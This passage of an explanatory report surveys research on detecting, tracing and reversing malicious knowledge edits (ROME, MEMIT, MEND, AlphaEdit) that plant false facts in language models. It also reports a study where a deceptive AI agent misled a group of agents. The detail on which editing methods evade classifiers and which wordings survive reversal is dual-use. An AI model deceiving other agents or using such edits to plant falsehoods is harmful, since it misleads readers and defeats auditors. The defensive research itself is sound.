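Comparing several sources helps readers only if the sources are independent. In the drug example, the article and the website that cites it both rely on the same answer from the edited model. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) reports a similar problem in groups of AI agents that each held part of the evidence about an event. One deceptive agent with key evidence could mislead the group, and honest agents sometimes kept passing on the false evidence after that agent had left. Adding observers without first-hand evidence made the group less likely to agree on the false answer but no more likely to agree on the right one. The paper recommends distinguishing first-hand evidence from repetition,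 which would also help readers.

Corrections can help after a false claim has spread. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, a general reminder to judge the evidence lowered the agents' acceptance of false claims only from 84 to 80 percent. Articles refuting the specific claim lowered it to 57 percent, and a correction sent directly to every agent lowered it to 28 percent. People may respond differently from the agents. Someone also has to discover that the claim is false before it can be corrected, and readers of the original article may never see the correction.

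Labels on AI-generated content might prompt readers to check a claim, but an article written with an edited model would carry the same label as one written with the official version. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires disclosure when someone publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest, but exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or organization takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper could therefore print the false claim about the drug without disclosing that AI generated the text if an editor had reviewed the article and missed the error.

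Publishers could record which model they used for each article, along with the model file's hash if they run it themselves. If someone later found a malicious edit in that model, the publishers could identify the articles they had used it for and check them again.

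## Detecting edited facts from a model's answers and hidden states

Anyone with a model's original weights can compare them with a copy's weights to see whether they differ. Without the original, an investigator has to look for signs of editing in the copy. *Has this Fact been Edited?* trained classifiers to find such signs in the way a model produces an answer. The classifiers recognized most edits made with ROME but did less well on edits made with other methods. Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alarms when few of the facts it checks have been edited.

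### Edited or learned

The investigator picks a fact, asks the model about it, and uses the classifier to classify the answer as coming from pre-training or from a later edit. This label doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. "Paris" counts as edited if an edit corrected the Eiffel Tower's location, while a false location the model learned from a bad website counts as unedited. The distinction can help a developer who finds an error decide whether to look for bad training data or for tampering.

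The classifier receives two sets of numbers for each answer:

- the hidden state in the last layer at the last token of the question, where the model has combined information about the subject and the relation
- the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token

The researchers used reworded questions, because an investigator wouldn't know the wording that an attacker had used for the edit.

The classifier itself is AdaBoost, an older machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. A tree sorts answers with simple tests, such as whether the highest probability exceeds a certain value. After building each tree, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, so the next tree concentrates on them. The trees then vote, and a tree with error rate ε has a vote of weight

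α = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

A tree that is wrong 20 percent of the time has a weight of about 1.39. The weight falls to 0.41 at 40 percent and to zero at 50 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin.

The researchers used four editing methods (ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN) on two models (GPT-J and GPT-2 XL), with facts from two datasets (zsRE and CounterFact), for 16 combinations in all. The paper calls these combinations 16 edited models, but with ROME and MEND the researchers made each edit separately in a fresh copy of the model. They left out memory-based methods because removing the added memory undoes those edits. For the detection tests, they kept only the edits that also worked on a reworded question.

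Each classifier learned from only 63 edited and 63 unedited facts, and half of the facts in the test sets were edited. As a control, the researchers trained classifiers on the same facts using numbers from the unedited models. These control classifiers did no better than chance, so the original classifiers weren't just recognizing which facts the researchers had chosen to edit.

### Why edited answers look different

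An edited model tends to assign an unusually high probability to the planted answer. Before editing, GPT-J's highest next-token probabilities were distributed almost identically for the facts to be edited and for other facts. The editing methods ROME and MEND raised these probabilities the most for the edited facts, followed by MEMIT and MALMEN. But MEND also raised them for unedited facts, which makes the edited ones harder to pick out. MALMEN changed the probabilities so little that its edits resembled ordinary facts.

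The hidden states differed in a similar way. The researchers projected them onto the single line that best separated edited facts from unedited ones. ROME's edits formed a fairly distinct group and MEMIT's a less distinct one, while MEND's and MALMEN's overlapped with the unedited facts. The difference first appeared at the edited layers or shortly after them. It was slightly clearer in the second-to-last layer than in the last, so using the last layer made the classifiers somewhat less accurate.

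Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, offer an explanation for this confidence. When they edited GPT-2 XL with ROME, the edited layer's signal towards the answer was 35 times stronger than normal. Attention in later layers then focused on this signal at the expense of the original fact. The unedited model gave its original answers an average probability of 0.045, while the planted answers averaged 0.87 after editing with ROME and 0.61 with MEMIT.

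Holmov and colleagues found that edits to very different facts depend on many of the same weights. They suggest that the edits therefore leave a common signature, which would explain how a classifier trained on some edits can recognize others. They studied only ROME and MEMIT, so the explanation may not apply to AlphaEdit or to meta-learning methods.

The signal may also be weaker in newer models. On Llama-3.2, with 3 billion weights, ROME raised the average probability only from about 0.00002 to 0.0002. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values, was 3.78 for ROME on GPT-2 XL but 0.34 on Llama-3.2. At 0.34, the two groups overlap heavily. However, the probabilities on Llama-3.2 are surprisingly low for answers the model is supposed to prefer, so the measurement may be flawed.

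### Scores by method

Two measures describe a detector's mistakes. Precision P is the share of its flags that are right, and recall R is the share of edits it flags. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives F1 scores in percent for classifiers that used both hidden states and probabilities, with zsRE first and CounterFact second. The "tuned" columns are for classifiers trained on GPT-J or GPT-2 XL and tested on edits in an instruction-tuned version of the same model.

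| Method | GPT-J | GPT-J, tuned | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 / 90.7 | 91.1 / 92.5 | 96.6 / 92.7 | 95.0 / 91.6 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 / 77.9 | 79.4 / 79.1 | 74.2 / 74.5 | 71.4 / 77.2 |
| MEND | 81.4 / 59.4 | Not tested | 72.5 / 53.6 | Not tested |
| MALMEN | 76.0 / 62.0 | 75.9 / 69.6 | 70.4 / 67.7 | 75.5 / 71.8 |

On a test set in which half the facts are edited, a detector that flags every fact has a precision of 50 percent and a recall of 100 percent, which gives an F1 of 67 percent. On CounterFact, the classifiers for MEND scored lower than this on both models. Using only the probabilities raised F1 for MEND on GPT-J from 59.4 to 76.5 percent, but the classifier then also flagged about 55 percent of the unedited facts.

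The results for the tuned models matter more in practice. An investigator with a suspicious model rarely knows which of its facts are edited, and so has no examples to train a classifier on. The investigator can make edits in the original model, train a classifier on those, and apply it to the suspicious one. This worked about as well as training on the suspicious model. But the researchers edited the models after they had been tuned, so the results don't show whether the classifiers would recognize edits made before fine-tuning.

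Classifiers trained on one dataset and tested on the other could also detect ROME and MEMIT edits, with F1 between 70 and 91 percent. They could not do the same for MALMEN edits, as a classifier trained on zsRE scored only 26 percent on MALMEN's CounterFact edits in the tuned GPT-J and 7 percent in the tuned GPT-2 XL.

In a harder test, every edited fact had an unedited counterpart with the same answer. For example, the classifier had to distinguish an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin from the true fact that Marlene Dietrich was born there. Its F1 score for MEMIT edits to GPT-J fell from 88.7 to 71.3 percent on zsRE and from 77.9 to 72.8 percent on CounterFact. Some of its earlier success must therefore have come from recognizing the answers rather than signs of editing.

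### Telling a correction from an attack

A detector that only flags edited facts can't distinguish malicious edits from legitimate ones. If a company has corrected 500 outdated facts in its model, a perfect detector will flag all 500. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models*, therefore trained classifiers to identify the type of edit as well.

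The paper's abstract mentions five harmful types of edit and one benign type, but the dataset has four harmful types: misinformation, offensive answers, harmful advice and bias. The benign type is factual updates, and a sixth category contains 275 of the 1,432 questions, whose answers were not edited.

Li and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and three newer models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They made the edits with GRACE, with FT-M, which fine-tunes a single layer, and with UnKE, which edits longer passages of text. Five of their eight classifiers used hidden states. The other three used BERT, a small language model common in text classification, to process the question and the answer, and two of those also used the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Li and colleagues couldn't edit the weights of closed models, so they imitated them by editing open models and giving the BERT classifiers only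 those models' output.

The average F1 was 74.5 percent over a reported 92 trials, although the results table lists 96. These are the ranges for four of the classifiers:

| Classifier | What it uses | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | Hidden state | 50–65% |
| Logistic regression | Hidden state | 77–85% |
| BERT | Question and answer | 72–82% |
| BERT with LSTM, a network for sequences | Question, answer and token probabilities | 76–86% |

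Even in the best case, 13.8 percent of the labels were wrong. Including probabilities with an LSTM reduced the average number of edited answers mislabeled as unedited from 34 with BERT alone to about 13, but increased the number of unedited answers mislabeled as edited from 24 to 31.

These classifiers may have learned little about editing, because the type of edit is often obvious from the question. A benign example asks which position the politician Cadwalader Evans held, while a misinformation example asks whether it is acceptable to cheat on taxes. A classifier can tell these apart by topic, and BERT did well without any information from inside the edited model.

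The results for failed edits support the same conclusion. After UnKE edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the planted answer to 1.4 percent of the questions, the same share as before the edit, but logistic regression still reached an F1 of 81 percent. Li and colleagues argue that even failed edits leave traces, which would help reveal what an attacker intended. They may be right, but a classifier that only recognized the topic of the question would get the same score.

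The best evidence comes from applying the classifiers to unedited models, where every answer should be labeled "unedited". The paper reports precision and recall averaged over the categories, and dividing recall by precision gives the share of correct labels. In 20 of 24 tests, the classifiers wrongly labeled more than 70 percent of the answers as edited. But a BERT classifier trained on FT-M edits labeled about 99 percent of Llama 3.1's answers correctly.

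Li and colleagues' work could help distinguish an edit that makes a model insulting from one that updates a politician's career. They didn't test the harder case, in which a malicious edit and a correction differ only in whether the new answer is true. The hidden states may not show whether it is true, so someone still has to look up the fact.

### False alarms when edits are rare

Half of the facts in the detection tests were edited, but the share in a downloaded model would probably be tiny. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector finds 95 percent of edits and wrongly flags 5 percent of unedited answers. If an investigator used it to check 10,000 answers, 10 of them edited, it would flag about 500 unedited answers and 9 or 10 edited ones.

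edits found = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

false alarms = 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

share of flags that are right = 9.5 / (9.5 + 499.5) ≈ 1.9%

More than 98 percent of the detector's flags would be wrong, even though it classifies about 95 percent of answers correctly. If 1,000 of the 10,000 answers were edited, 68 percent of its flags would be correct.

The measured scores lead to similar results. On a test set in which half the facts are edited, the share of unedited facts that a classifier flags is R(1 − P)/P. The next table applies the rates for GPT-J on zsRE to the same 10,000 answers:

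| Detector | Unedited answers flagged | Edits found, out of 10 | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 5% | 9.5 | 500 | 1.9% |
| For ROME | 1.4% | 9.7 | 140 | 6.6% |
| For MEMIT | 12.6% | 9.0 | 1,260 | 0.7% |
| For MALMEN | 23.0% | 7.5 | 2,300 | 0.3% |

The classifier for ROME had an F1 of 98 percent, but about 14 of every 15 flags would still be false alarms.

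Testing each flagged fact again with different wording could help. If the errors in the two tests were independent, the illustrative detector would flag 9 edits and 25 unedited answers both times, so about a quarter of the remaining flags would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that is very confident about a genuine fact will probably be confident however the investigator phrases the question.

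The flags are more useful as a list of answers to check than as proof of tampering. With the illustrative detector, a person would have to look up about 509 answers instead of 10,000 and would miss one edit in 20. Acting on unchecked flags would be risky. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a way to undo chosen edits, but they assume the edited facts have already been correctly identified. If the list contained 500 false alarms, the procedure could damage 500 unedited facts.

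### What an investigator needs to know beforehand

The classifiers in *Has this Fact been Edited?* learn from labeled examples of edits made with one method. To produce such examples, an investigator must guess which method the attacker used and apply it to a model of the same family. The researchers list unknown editing methods and models edited with several methods as limitations.

Mao and colleagues trained a similar classifier for EditRisk-Bench and detected ROME and MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL with high accuracy. They found that such detectors need training for each editing method and do not generalize well to methods they weren't trained on.

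Li and colleagues are more optimistic about detecting edits made with unfamiliar methods. They trained classifiers on edits made with one method, tested them on edits made with another, and compared precision, recall and F1 with the results for a familiar method. In 111 of 144 comparisons, the score was above 60 percent of its usual level. This threshold is low, since a classifier that normally scores 80 percent would meet it with 49. In one of the worst cases, logistic regression trained on FT-M edits in Llama 2 had an F1 of 16.5 percent on GRACE edits, compared with 81.6 percent when trained on GRACE edits. Where the scores stayed high, the classifiers may again have relied on the topics of the questions, which were the same for every method.

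Detection is also harder for users of a closed model, who can't see its hidden states, though they may see some probabilities. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, using the 10 highest probabilities instead of 1,000 usually made little difference, although it lowered scores for MALMEN by up to 9 points. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI and DeepSeek provided the top 20 probabilities for each token and Grok the top 8, while Claude provided none. Even with these, an outsider can't edit a closed model's weights to create training examples for a detector. In-context edits are easier to study because anyone can add text to a prompt, and Mao and colleagues detected IKE edits from output probabilities alone.

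A falsehood planted by extensive fine-tuning may be harder to find. *Has this Fact been Edited?* doesn't cover fine-tuning, and the FT-M edits that Li and colleagues tested change only one layer. Slocum and colleagues found that a model's hidden states for plausible falsehoods planted by extensive fine-tuning often resemble those for genuine facts. A detector trained to detect editing might still find a difference, but it couldn't rely on the hidden states for planted falsehoods resembling those for other false statements.

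The investigator also needs a list of facts to test and, as with a hosted model, has to guess which subjects to include. A longer list is more likely to include the edited fact but also produces more false alarms.

Detection research has moved slowly on these problems. In a September 2026 overview of the field, Jiang and colleagues name only three studies on detecting edits: *Has this Fact been Edited?*, the work by Li and colleagues, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*. The last removes the need for a list, because it uses random inputs to look for the edited weights and then infers from those weights what the edit changed.

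## Tracing and reversing edits from the weights

An investigator who has the original model can find an edit by subtracting its weights from those of the edited model. Without the original, they can work from the edited weights alone, which still contain traces of the planted answer. Deleting part of these weights often brings the old answer back. These methods work best on ROME edits to older models and less well on newer models and some other editing methods.

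### Subtracting the original weights

Subtracting a weight matrix in the official model from the same matrix in a suspicious copy gives zero unless someone has changed it. A ROME edit changes one matrix, and a MEMIT edit changes matrices in a few neighboring layers. Copying the original matrices back undoes either edit completely.

The rank of the difference, which is its number of linearly independent rows, also shows how many facts somebody edited. A ROME update has rank one, and a MEMIT batch of 50 facts normally has rank 50. A platform could use this to check a publisher's list of edits. If the publisher declares 20 MEMIT edits and the difference has rank 21, the list is probably incomplete.

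The count is reliable only if the copy differs from the original in no other way. If someone has also fine-tuned the model to summarise news better, ΔW contains both changes, and restoring the original matrices removes the improvement along with the edit.

### From the difference to the edited fact

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, compared a model's weights before and after an edit to work out which facts had been changed. Their method finds the subject first and then the relation.

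ROME's update is Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, so multiplying it by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves Λk*ᵀ, a matrix whose rows are all multiples of the subject's key k*. In the earlier two-number example, C was diag(2, 1) and ROME added (2/3, 4/3) to the second row of W:

second row of ΔW·C = (2/3 · 2, 4/3 · 1) = (4/3, 4/3)

This row points in the same direction as (1, 1), the key of the edited subject. For MEMIT, the same multiplication gives

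ΔW·C₀ = R(I + K₁ᵀC₀⁻¹K₁)⁻¹K₁ᵀ

Each row of the result is a mixture of the keys of all the edited subjects.

A key is only a list of numbers, so the investigator has to match it to a name. Sun and colleagues put each candidate name into a generic sentence, run it through the original model, record the name's key k and compute

score = ‖Vᵀk‖ / ‖k‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, and the columns of V are perpendicular vectors of length one that span the directions found in the previous step. A score of 1 means the key lies entirely within those directions. In the example, the key (1, 1) scores 1, (1, 0) scores 0.71 and (1, −1) scores 0. A generic sentence is enough because a subject's key hardly depends on the words around the name.

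To find the relation, Sun and colleagues put candidate questions about the subject to both models and compare the entropy of the answers, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p

relation score = (H before − H after) / H after

An edit makes the model give the planted answer a very high probability, so the edited question should have the largest relative drop in H. If H falls from 2 to 0.1 for a question about the Eiffel Tower's location, the score is 19. If it falls from 2 to 1.9 for a question about the tower's height, the score is about 0.05. The investigator can then ask both models the highest-scoring question to get the planted answer from the edited model and the old answer from the original.

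On Llama3-8B-Instruct, with facts from CounterFact, the method found more than 99 percent of the edited subjects. The questions it recovered were 88 percent semantically similar to the real ones.

These results depend on having the original and edited weights, knowledge of the editing method and its settings, an estimate of C, and lists of candidates that include the true subject and relation. Someone auditing a copy of an open-weight model can get the original weights and estimate C from public text, but a list that includes the true subject is harder to get. The method returns as many names as there were edits, even if the right ones aren't on the list, so an auditor should distrust a top-ranked name with a low score.

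Sun and colleagues present their method as an attack on privacy, because companies may use editing to remove personal data. Suppose a company edits an open-weight model to remove Alice's phone number and publishes the new version. Anyone who kept the old version can compare the two, discover that the edit concerned Alice's phone number, and ask the old model, which still contains it. The same comparison can help an auditor find out what an unknown publisher has changed.

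### Tracing with only the edited model

An investigator may not have the original weights, for instance because the publisher of an edited copy doesn't say which model it came from. The methods in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* need only the edited model.

The first step is to find the edited layer. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, a ROME update pushes more than 80 percent of a matrix's rows in the same direction, which makes the rows more alike. The average cosine similarity between rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.00009 in the unedited GPT-2 XL matrix. After editing, it averaged 0.006 to 0.018, depending on the relation. On Llama 3, the update pushes about half the rows one way and half the other, so the similarity hardly changes and can't be used to find the edited layer.

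The researchers then used EditScope, the paper's tracing method, to try to recover the planted object from the edited matrix. They made hundreds of edits, each to a fresh copy of the model. They inserted the edited matrices one at a time and trained the other weights in one layer until the model responded with the planted object. The input was always the same five invented tokens, so only the edited matrix varied. Given a matrix edited to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should produce "Rome" without being asked about the tower.

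For ROME, EditScope was trained on 600 edits from 20 relations, then tested on 300 other edits from those relations and 330 from 11 relations not used in training. The table shows how often it named the planted object for ROME and other editing methods.

| Editing method and model | Same relations as in training | New relations |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 99.40% | 99.70% |
| ROME, GPT-J | 97.60% | 94.42% |
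| ROME, Llama 3 | 96.47% | 91.21% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.20% | 87.45% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.72% | 99.52% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.19% | 83.35% |
| MEMIT, Mistral-7B | 66.19% | 61.21% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 | 2.83% | 0.08% |

The researchers think EditScope works because most of these methods make the model far too confident in the planted object, so even a meaningless input can make the model produce it. They think EditScope fails on AlphaEdit because AlphaEdit's edits are less pronounced.

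Each training edit started from the original matrix, which the investigator supposedly doesn't have. The accuracy figures don't reflect this obstacle. A creator or platform with the original could train EditScope, but it could also just subtract the original from the suspicious matrix. An investigator without the original might be able to make the training edits on top of the suspicious matrix, but the experiments don't test this. The experiments also used matrices with one edit each, so it is unclear what EditScope would produce for a matrix with five edits.

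Identifying the edited fact also requires knowing its relation and subject. To predict the relation, the researchers trained a simple classifier on compressed versions of the edited matrices. Choosing among 30 relations, it was right 65 percent of the time on GPT-2 XL, 57 percent on GPT-J and 27 percent on Llama 3, compared with about 4 percent for their random baseline. The subject remains unknown, but an investigator who knows that the object is "Rome" can ask the model about a list of landmarks and look for any that it wrongly places there. This is much less work than checking every kind of fact.

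### Reversal by dropping the largest components

The same paper describes a way to undo an edit without knowing anything about it. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices:

W′ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition writes the weight matrix as a sum of components, ordered from largest to smallest. Each component combines two vectors of length one, u and v, with a singular value σ that gives its size. A ROME update is itself a rank-one matrix, and usually a large one, so the researchers expected to find it among the largest components. To reverse the edit, they deleted the k largest components.

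Suppose the original matrix is diag(1, 1, 1), which returns every key unchanged, and an edit adds 10 to its first entry. The edited matrix is diag(11, 1, 1), with singular values 11, 1 and 1. Deleting the component with the largest singular value leaves diag(0, 1, 1).

| Key | Original output | Edited output | Output after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (11, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
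| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |

Deleting the 11 removes the edit, but it also removes the original 1. The method has to delete the whole 11 because the edited matrix doesn't show how much of it came from the edit. A real model can often still give its original answer because other components and layers also contribute to that answer.

An edit isn't always the largest component. If the original were diag(20, 1, 1) and the edit added 10 to the second entry, the result would be diag(20, 11, 1). Deleting only the largest component would remove the 20, which is unrelated to the edit, and leave the edit in place. Removing the edit this way would take two deletions.

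The researchers tested this on 310 ROME edits per model. They counted a reversal as successful if the model's next token matched the original model's, whether or not that token was correct.

| Model | Original answer back, k = 1 | Best result | Planted answer still given at best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% |
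| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% |

On GPT-2 XL, the largest component pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME update, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 on GPT-J and only 0.20 on Llama 3, where the edit was spread across several components. This explains why deleting one component is nearly enough to reverse the edit on GPT-2 XL but has almost no effect on Llama 3.

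The researchers found the best k by comparing answers with those of the original model, which an investigator wouldn't have. This matters little for ROME, since using k = 15 for every model would have given success rates of 93.9, 78.7, 80.0 and 62.6 percent.

Removing the planted answer is easier than recovering the old one. Llama 3 originally gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian. An edit changed the answer to Belgium, and reversing the edit changed it to the United States. Reversal failed to remove one planted answer from Qwen2.5, which still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series.

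Reversing edits by deleting components appears to do little further damage to a model's other abilities, though only one experiment tested this. The researchers deleted 15 components from copies of Llama 3 edited with ROME, and the copies did about as well as before on six language tests, including MMLU. The experiment didn't compare them with the original model, so it doesn't show whether the edits themselves had already done damage.

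Deleting components can also help reveal that a matrix has been edited. The researchers gave models 100 passages from Wikipedia, deleted between 0 and 15 components, and counted how many different continuations each passage produced. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited ones. The averages were closer on Llama 3, at 1.36 and 1.84. Unlike the test of similar rows, this test separates the two averages on Llama 3, but the investigator has to know what is normal for an unedited matrix.

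### Other editing methods and large batches

MEND's edits were mostly in the largest component of each edited matrix. Deleting it restored 74 percent of the original answers on GPT-2 XL and 71 percent on GPT-J, and almost no planted answers remained. Deleting more components restored fewer answers. With two gone, GPT-J gave only 11 percent of its original answers, so an investigator who deleted 15 components (k = 15) from every suspicious model would do badly on MEND edits.

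MEMIT and AlphaEdit each change several matrices, and the researchers deleted components from every matrix changed. They also tested models with 1,000 edits. The table gives the highest share of original answers restored.

| Number of edits | MEMIT, GPT-J | MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Not tested | 55% | 81% | 64% |
| 1,000 at once | 59% | 47% | 81% | 63% |
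| 1,000 in batches of 100 | 59% | 49% | 81% | 62% |

Reversal still worked well as the number of edits grew, but AlphaEdit edits needed far more deletions than ROME edits. Reversing a single AlphaEdit edit worked best with 475 of each edited matrix's 1,600 components deleted on GPT-2 XL (about 30 percent) and 2,162 of 4,096 on Llama 3 (more than half). The test of other abilities covered only ROME with 15 deletions, so it is unknown how well Llama 3 still works after losing half of several matrices, even if it gives the original answer to most of the edited questions.

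The weaker results on Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are a concern because people are more likely to download those models than the older GPT-2 XL. The newer models also differ from the GPT models in size and design, so age may not explain the weaker results. After MEMIT edits, reversal restored 75 percent of the answers on Mistral-7B but only 55 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size. None of the reversal experiments in this section used a model with more than 8 billion weights.

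### Reversing chosen edits

Deleting the largest components removes edits indiscriminately, including corrections. A company that had updated 99 facts and used this method to remove one malicious edit would lose its own updates too. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried to reverse selected edits and keep the others, using only the edited model and a list of the facts to reverse.

This method assumes that different edits use different entries within the largest components. It places a gate, a number between 0 and 1, on every entry of the vectors u and v in the largest 256 components for GPT-2 XL, or 512 for the other models. A gate near 1 leaves its entry almost unchanged, while a gate near 0 nearly removes it. Suppose two edits share the vector v = (0.6, 0.8), and the first edit depends on the first entry while the second depends on the second. Setting the first gate to 0 gives (0, 0.8). The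 method then rescales the vector to its original length, giving (0, 1), which removes the first edit and keeps the second.

It learns the gates by minimizing

L = λ₁Lᵣₑf + λ₂Lᵢₙₜ

Lᵣₑf is small if the model answers the listed questions like a reference model with all of those components removed. Lᵢₙₜ is small if the gates have little effect at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name, where ROME and MEMIT make their changes. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. In a test with CounterFact on GPT-2 XL, removing Lᵢₙₜ reduced the share of other edits kept from 74 to 23 percent.

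Jiang and colleagues made 100 edits in each model and reversed 50. They compared selective reversal with using the reference model itself, which removes all edits, and with using AlphaEdit to edit the 50 facts back, with the reference model's answers as targets. In the table, the first number is the share of selected facts for which the model's next token matched the original model's. The second is the share of other edited facts for which it still matched the edited model's. All the edits were made with ROME, and the questions are rewordings of the ones used for the edits.

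| Dataset and model | Remove all edits | Edit back | Selective reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, GPT-2 XL | 95% / 21% | 85% / 85% | 96% / 74% |
| CounterFact, Mistral-7B | 84% / 31% | 81% / 94% | 84% / 90% |
| CounterFact, Llama 3 | 79% / 31% | 76% / 91% | 76% / 84% |
| zsRE, GPT-2 XL | 99% / 4% | 99% / 47% | 97% / 77% |
| zsRE, Mistral-7B | 97% / 37% | 97% / 77% | 95% / 93% |
| zsRE, Llama 3 | 79% / 4% | 61% / 86% | 73% / 87% |

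Selective reversal is clearly better than removing everything. Compared with editing facts back, it kept more of the other edits on zsRE but fewer on CounterFact. Jiang and colleagues think repeated subjects partly explain the difference, since editing facts back can damage earlier edits to the same subject.

Editing back looks like the better way to reverse a single malicious edit. In tests that reversed one ROME edit at a time in GPT-J and Llama 2, editing back preserved at least 98 percent of the other edits, while selective reversal preserved 92 to 93 percent. Both methods restored the selected fact about equally often.

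Edits spread over several layers were harder to separate. On Llama 3 edited by MEMIT with facts from CounterFact, selective reversal restored 59 percent of the selected facts and kept only 55 percent of the others. On GPT-J, it barely reversed the edits, raising agreement with the original answers from 35 to 40 percent.

Selective reversal worked less well on the exact wording of the original edit. On Llama 3 with CounterFact, it restored 76 percent of the answers to reworded questions but 46 percent of the answers to the questions used for the edits. For GPT-2 XL, the figures were 96 and 59 percent. An investigator who doesn't know the attacker's wording could therefore believe that an edit is gone when that wording still triggers it.

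Jiang and colleagues tested the general abilities of MEMIT-edited copies of Llama 3, and scores on six language tests changed little after the edits were reversed. Selective reversal can hardly do better than the reference model it learns from.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues found that a single change can undo many different edits. They trained a mask of ones and zeros that determines which weights in an edited matrix to keep and which to remove. The training aimed to make the original answer more probable than the planted one, remove few weights, and keep the model's overall predictions close to those of the original model.

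For ROME, the researchers trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits from 10 relations, applying it to a different edited matrix for each example. If every edit depended on its own set of weights, no single mask could reverse them all. They then tested the mask on 1,700 new edits from the same relations. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits at once, trained a mask for one of the edited layers, and tested it on another 1,000 edits.

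The columns for training and test edits show how often the original answer became more probable than the planted one. The next column shows how often the model's top answer to a test question once again matched the original model's top answer.

| Method and model | Weights removed | Training edits | Test edits | Original top answer, test | Perplexity: original, edited, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
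| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% | 17.8, 44.5, 25.7 |
| ROME, Llama-3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% | 9.5, 9.6, 10.1 |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% | 7.4, 8.1, 7.8 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% | 17.8, 17.9, 19.0 |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% | 9.5, 10.8, 12.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% | 7.4, 7.7, 7.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the result as 80 percent of training edits and over 70 percent of test edits, but the figure for ROME on Qwen2.5 is 68 percent. As with deleting components, the results on new edits are weakest on Qwen2.5.

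The mask's side effects differ by model. ROME had badly damaged GPT-2 XL, and the mask repaired much of that damage. On Llama-3.2, perplexity was worse with the mask than with the edit alone, especially after MEMIT.

Training a mask requires the original model and the original answers, so a creator or a platform would have to train it. They could then give the mask to people who have only an edited copy. The mask should work on facts that were not in its training data, but the tests did not include new relations.

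A mask may also protect a model in advance. When Holmov and colleagues kept the mask active during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98 to 38 percent. They conclude that edits need the masked weights to succeed, but more than a third of the edits still worked, so it is safer to say that most edits need them.

### Old facts under the edit

These results suggest that ROME and MEMIT usually suppress an old fact rather than overwrite it. Removing weights can't add the fact that Marie Curie discovered radium, so if the answer "radium" returns after part of the edited matrix is removed, the information needed to produce it must have survived somewhere in the model.

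Attention in an edited model's later layers concentrates on the edited layer's strong signal, but Holmov and colleagues found that the later MLPs behave much as they did before the edit, which suggests that they still process the original fact. In Llama-3.2, attention jumped in layers 19 to 21, and a rise in MLP activity followed. Both increases disappeared when the mask was applied.

This would explain why edited models so often fail multi-hop questions. A direct question triggers the strong signal from the edited layer, but a question with several steps may reach the old fact by another route. Holmov and colleagues also cite work by Xie and colleagues in which edited models returned to their original answers under adversarial prompts.

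The mask brought back the original model's top answer for 60 to 78 percent of the test edits, which requires restoring the old behavior. This share is better evidence of restoration than the share of cases in which the original answer became more probable than the planted one, because a mask could achieve that just by making the planted answer less likely.

For a substantial minority of edits, the old answer did not come back. The information may be gone in those cases, or the mask may have removed weights that the model needed to express it. Fine-tuning likewise sometimes removes a planted answer without restoring the original, leaving a third answer instead. Holmov and colleagues studied only ROME and MEMIT. The high recovery rates after deleting one component from MEND's edits suggest that old facts often survive that method too, but MEND may suppress them in a different way.

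## Why exposure differs between the groups

Creators can use almost every known method of finding and removing an edit, while people who read an article written with an edited model can use hardly any. When Youssef and colleagues rated the four groups, tracing and reversing edits to a model's weights were still proposals for future research. The methods published since then mostly help people who have the weights, so the gap between the groups has probably widened.

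### The ratings and the reasons for them

| Group | Vulnerability | Attack likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
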